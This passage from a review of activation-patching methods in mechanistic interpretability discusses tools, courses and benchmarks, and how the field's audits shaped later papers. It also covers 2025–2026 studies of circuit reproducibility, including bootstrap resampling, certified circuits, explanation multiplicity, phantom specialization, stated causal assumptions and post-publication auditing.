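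Accuracy makes Wessel's results easy to understand, such as a rise from 1% to 56%, but it can hide gradual effects, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned. Wessel also sets heads to zero in one experiment, against the usual advice. Adding a vector extracted from ten-example runs raised accuracy on the ABA pattern to 86%, and zeroing nine heads that retrieve the answer reduced it to 13%. Some of this drop could come from the unnatural zero values. On the ABB pattern, zeroing seven different heads left accuracy at 89%, so zeroing heads does not always disrupt this model.

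### Tools, teaching and benchmarks

Researchers also learn methods from software and courses. Tools can affect which model they study. For example, van Dort and Heuss chose Llama-3.1-8B partly because TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, supports it.

*PatchLens* builds matched prompts into its interface. The user writes a source prompt and a slightly different target prompt, then drags an activation from one to the other. The demonstration uses the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, as Zhang and Nanda's example does. In a study with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 people using the tool wrote their own prompts. The interface provides the experiment's format, but users still have to choose a good comparison. In an earlier workshop on a related technique, participants wrote single prompts fairly easily but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion.

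*reward-lens* treats a preferred and a rejected answer as the clean and corrupted inputs. This is convenient because reward models are already trained on such pairs. But two answers can differ in length, style and content at once, so a patch between them can't isolate one property as symmetric token replacement can. The library still offers zero ablation. It also has a warning, based on work by Grant and colleagues, that flags a patch as harmful if the activation is far from normal ones and has a large effect. Liu and Chen's tests of such distances suggest treating this flag with caution.

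Researchers also pick up patching habits from courses, which differ in what they teach. A researcher who worked on the docstring study taught noising as the default, remarked that Nanda's tutorials usually began with denoising, and advised checking both. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, has students practise patching on the indirect-object circuit, so they learn name replacement and logit difference from a worked example before they read any audit.

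The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) goes further than a tool or a course by fixing the counterfactual prompts for each task and scoring circuits by their faithfulness. Researchers therefore cannot raise a score by choosing more favourable prompts. However, Miller and colleagues' results imply that the best circuit on the benchmark is only the best one for those prompts.

### How far the audits explain these choices

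The clearest evidence that the audits and the 2024 guide influenced later papers is that some cite them when choosing a method. Poonia and Jain cite the guide when they choose denoising, and van Breda and Acar cite the audits when they decide against using zeros or noise.

Andersen and colleagues adopt Zhang and Nanda's standard-deviation rule for detecting heads. They try four cutoffs, from 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, together with four minimum effect sizes. They then judge other methods against the smallest resulting circuit that reaches 75% performance. The cutoff is therefore tuned, and its value partly determines which circuit they treat as correct.

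The same paper changes Greater-Than to fit a common format, measuring a difference in logits instead of probabilities and searching only attention heads. Hanna and colleagues had found that four MLPs contribute most directly to the answer, and that two of them specify which years are greater. A search restricted to heads can find the heads that supply those MLPs with the start year, but it can't find the MLPs.

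Other similarities have older sources. Wang and colleagues replaced names and measured logit difference in their 2022 study of indirect objects. All four 2023 studies took their replacement values from real prompts, and two compared the logits of right and wrong answers. Poonia and Jain cite the multiple-choice study by Lieberum and colleagues and use nearly the same measure. They credit symmetric token replacement to the 2022 papers on factual recall and indirect objects. Wessel takes the method for finding heads from an earlier study of the same circuit and cites neither Zhang and Nanda nor the 2024 guide.

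Some of the researchers who made these recommendations had also worked on earlier patching studies. Nanda supervised the docstring study and co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, the 2023 audit and the 2024 guide. Heimersheim co-wrote the docstring study and the guide. Their recommendations therefore drew partly on methods they were already using, and later researchers could have learned those methods from either the earlier studies or the recommendations.

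The use of Gaussian-noise corruption would be a better test of the audits' influence, because the method was widely used when Zhang and Nanda advised against it. Counting how often new papers used it before and after 2023, separately for tasks that did and did not allow matched prompts, could show whether researchers changed course. The eleven papers here cannot provide that count. The method is still used where matched inputs are hard to make, as in the 2026 study of object hallucination that adds noise to images.

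## Do agreed practices make results reproducible? Studies of 2025 and 2026

Two teams can follow the same recommendations and still publish different circuits, because the recommendations leave many settings open and each team uses its own sample of prompts. In 2025, researchers began to measure how much these differences affect the circuits found. They mostly studied automated circuit searches, which are fast enough to repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

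### Resampling the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The true value for each connection would be its average indirect effect over every prompt that could represent the task. Researchers can only average over a finite dataset, and they then use a cutoff to decide which connections belong to the circuit. Another sample would give slightly different averages and perhaps a different circuit.

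The researchers first patched each connection in GPT-2 small on individual Greater-Than and indirect-object prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, a version of attribution patching that scores connections, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average over many prompts can be reliable even if results vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean (0.5/√100). But if many connections have averages near the cutoff, even small errors can change which ones are included in the circuit.

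To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten connections that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

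| Change to the data | Overlap | Circuit error | Overlap, two tasks | Circuit error, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first two columns of figures show the published averages over GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. These averages cover three tasks, but the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of them, subject-verb agreement. The last two columns leave that task out so that the rows are comparable.

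Surprisingly, resampling gave the least stable circuits, even though the bootstrap is meant to imitate the differences between fresh datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than individual connections survive sampling noise. However, the circuits also differed greatly in quality. For the base Llama model on the indirect-object task, circuits from resampled data disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some other setting, such as the size of the datasets, may have differed between the two experiments.

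Stability also depended on the model and task. Every resample produced the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, while the average overlap was 0.33 for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

Changing the search settings also had large effects. In the instruction-tuned model, seven combinations of settings produced indirect-object circuits of only 3 to 12 connections, some with almost no overlap. Each circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none performed the task well. Results were more consistent for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where 330 circuits found with different settings included only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections in total. Seven connections appeared in over 80% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%.

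Méloux and colleagues recommend using at least 100 resamples and reporting the average overlap between circuits and the standard deviation of the circuit error divided by its mean. They also recommend varying the search settings and the strength of the corruption. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but only one of their own eight combinations of model and task reaches it under resampling. The threshold is harder for small circuits to reach, since two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

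They caution that instability does not prove that a task has several correct circuits, because more data or better estimates might reduce the instability.

One response is to keep only what survives resampling. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search on many random subsets of the prompts and include a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each subset omits every prompt with probability p, they prove, at a chosen confidence level, that these decisions would not change after up to

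r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, rounded down. With τ and p both at 0.9, for example, r is 4. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. This guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not a different measure or replacement value.

### Thousands of ways to analyse one task

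*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) also varied those other choices. Its motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's general logic. A circuit is useful evidence of that logic only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible account. The study is a preprint by a single author, who registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

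The experiment searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using software that Miller and colleagues had released with their study of circuit scores. Mahale took every option from published implementations. One of the seven search objectives crashed on this task, which left six. Two of the seven ablation methods do not use a corrupted prompt, and the other five can each use four kinds, which makes 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations. With four measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds, the total is

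6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine short statements describing the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, which left 7,561 with a statement.

The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

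F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose five analysts study the same model, and three conclude "early layers" and two "late layers". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and N(N − 1) is 5 × 4 = 20, so F = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. This matches the share of pairs that disagree, which is six of the ten possible pairs of analysts.

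In the experiment, 73.2% of pairs of specifications led to different statements (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%.

Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made one of the choices in the same way:

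| Choice that everyone makes alike | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Measure | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a measure, as Zhang and Nanda's advice would encourage, helps most but leaves well over half of the pairs in disagreement.

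Differences in circuit size explain much of the result, since the published circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate falls to 27.5%, a much larger drop than from standardising any of the seven choices. If the statement mentions only the layers, the rate is 27.1%, so about a quarter of pairs disagree on where the circuit lies, down from three quarters. Both rates are still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

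Size also affects the study's median overlap between circuits, which was 4%. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The published counts imply that in about 47% of pairs one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their overlap to 4% or less. The low median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size agree.

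Random circuits of the same size as the discovered ones had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits are more stable than chance and contain information about the model. Without adjusting for size, the random circuits looked more stable, at 67.7%. Mahale calls this an artefact, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP and so always leads to the same statement.

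Another problem is that 52.3% of the specifications produced no circuit, and these failures were spread very unevenly across the four metrics. The search returned no circuit in 0.3% of cases for comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit changes the output, but in 63.0% for KL divergence, 67.9% for logit difference and 77.9% for sufficiency, which scores the circuit on its own. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned quarter, so the headline figure mostly reflects the results for that metric.

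The grid also gives every option equal weight, but researchers who follow the audits would choose from a small part of it. The flip rate shows how much the options allow studies to disagree, not how often two actual studies do. The experiment covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

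Two circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, from rarer to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

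The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 between circuits from repeated searches within a band. A researcher who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily mistake this variation between searches for evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five conditions share and added those found for only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly on that band's words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they were found for and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The researchers call such differences "phantom specialization". They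 suggest that the models contain redundant routes, and that small differences between prompts determine which route the search keeps.

A control experiment showed that the test can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

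Another experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues provides weaker evidence. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. However, copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the state nearly contains the finished answer. The result shows that the models represent answers similarly across bands, but not that they compute them the same way.

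In Pythia-1.4B, switching from resample to mean ablation lowered the gain on other bands from 97% to 66% of the original gain, although the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The choice between testing nodes and testing edges, one of the six choices Miller and colleagues had listed, had a larger effect. Keeping every outgoing connection of the shared components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

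Mahale replies to the argument with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two circuits each answer 90% of examples correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of examples and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% even though κ is 0. In the GPT-2 experiment, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples and κ was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

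Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, so by the same calculation, unrelated errors alone would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. The reported agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the case for one has to rest on the transfer experiments.

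But a low kappa doesn't establish that circuits use different mechanisms either. A third of the circuits in the GPT-2 experiment had only 10 connections. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names, so they can't show how working circuits differ. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits with accuracy of up to 95%, but when accuracy is that high, kappa depends on a few errors, and ablating the rest of the model may have caused them.

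The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation method and each model's threshold fixed during the search and changed only the words. Their results show that different lists of connections are not sufficient evidence of different mechanisms, but they do not show that circuits found with other settings would be interchangeable. When they selected circuits of the same size with a form of edge attribution patching, accuracy in the four larger models was only 2% to 15%.

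Mahale's design shows how much a written description depends on the analyst's choices, but it cannot show whether working circuits compute the answer differently. The conflict between "early layers" and "late layers" is a problem for anyone who has to document a model, whether or not the circuits differ in this way. The transfer test is more informative for understanding how the model works.

### Causal claims without stated assumptions

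Reporting all the settings would still not tell readers why a patching result supports a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions behind them. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate dormant pathways.
- The measure captures the behaviour in question.

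A large patching effect does not test the second assumption, as Makelov and colleagues' work on subspaces had shown.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers to see whether researchers state such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately from four areas of interpretability and included the studies by Wang and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Makelov and colleagues. One person classified all the papers. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, but six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so partly.

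The extension to thirty papers is much weaker evidence than the ten-paper sample, because its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated section in any of the thirty papers, but an abstract would seldom reveal one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, yet they call the absence of these sections their robust finding. Their evidence for it comes from the ten papers, which they did not select to be representative.

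The coders also often disagreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, giving the same code in only 57% of cases (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu see this as a sign that papers state assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules would have the same effect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for a causal argument, depending on how coding disagreements were resolved.

Researchers may have examined an issue even if their paper has no section on it. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed in the worst cases. Lin and Liu also criticise them for never addressing a concern about parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues published a year after Wang and colleagues' paper.

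The proposal does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This could help readers identify why two analysts reach different conclusions, though it would not make the analysts find the same circuit.

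### Reviewing results after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with such a disagreement. Two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations of how a small network works, and a third later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs a way to keep checking results after publication.

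They propose a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, partial experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Much of this material already exists in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads, where it is hard to find and easily lost. The platform would credit contributors and record which claims depend on which evidence, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when one result fails. It is still only a proposal, and it would need many users to work.

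Researchers would develop guidelines on the same platform by proposing a practice, arguing about it with evidence from posted experiments, and revising it as new results came in. For activation patching, Lan and colleagues suggest testing several distributions of prompts and reporting how the outcome varies. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, partly because the field is still working out what good practice is. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe its standards as still evolving.

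Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". They want researchers to treat compliance with guidelines as one consideration among many when judging a study. Readers can use a checklist to confirm that a team used matched prompts and logit difference, but not that another team using the same methods would find the same circuit.
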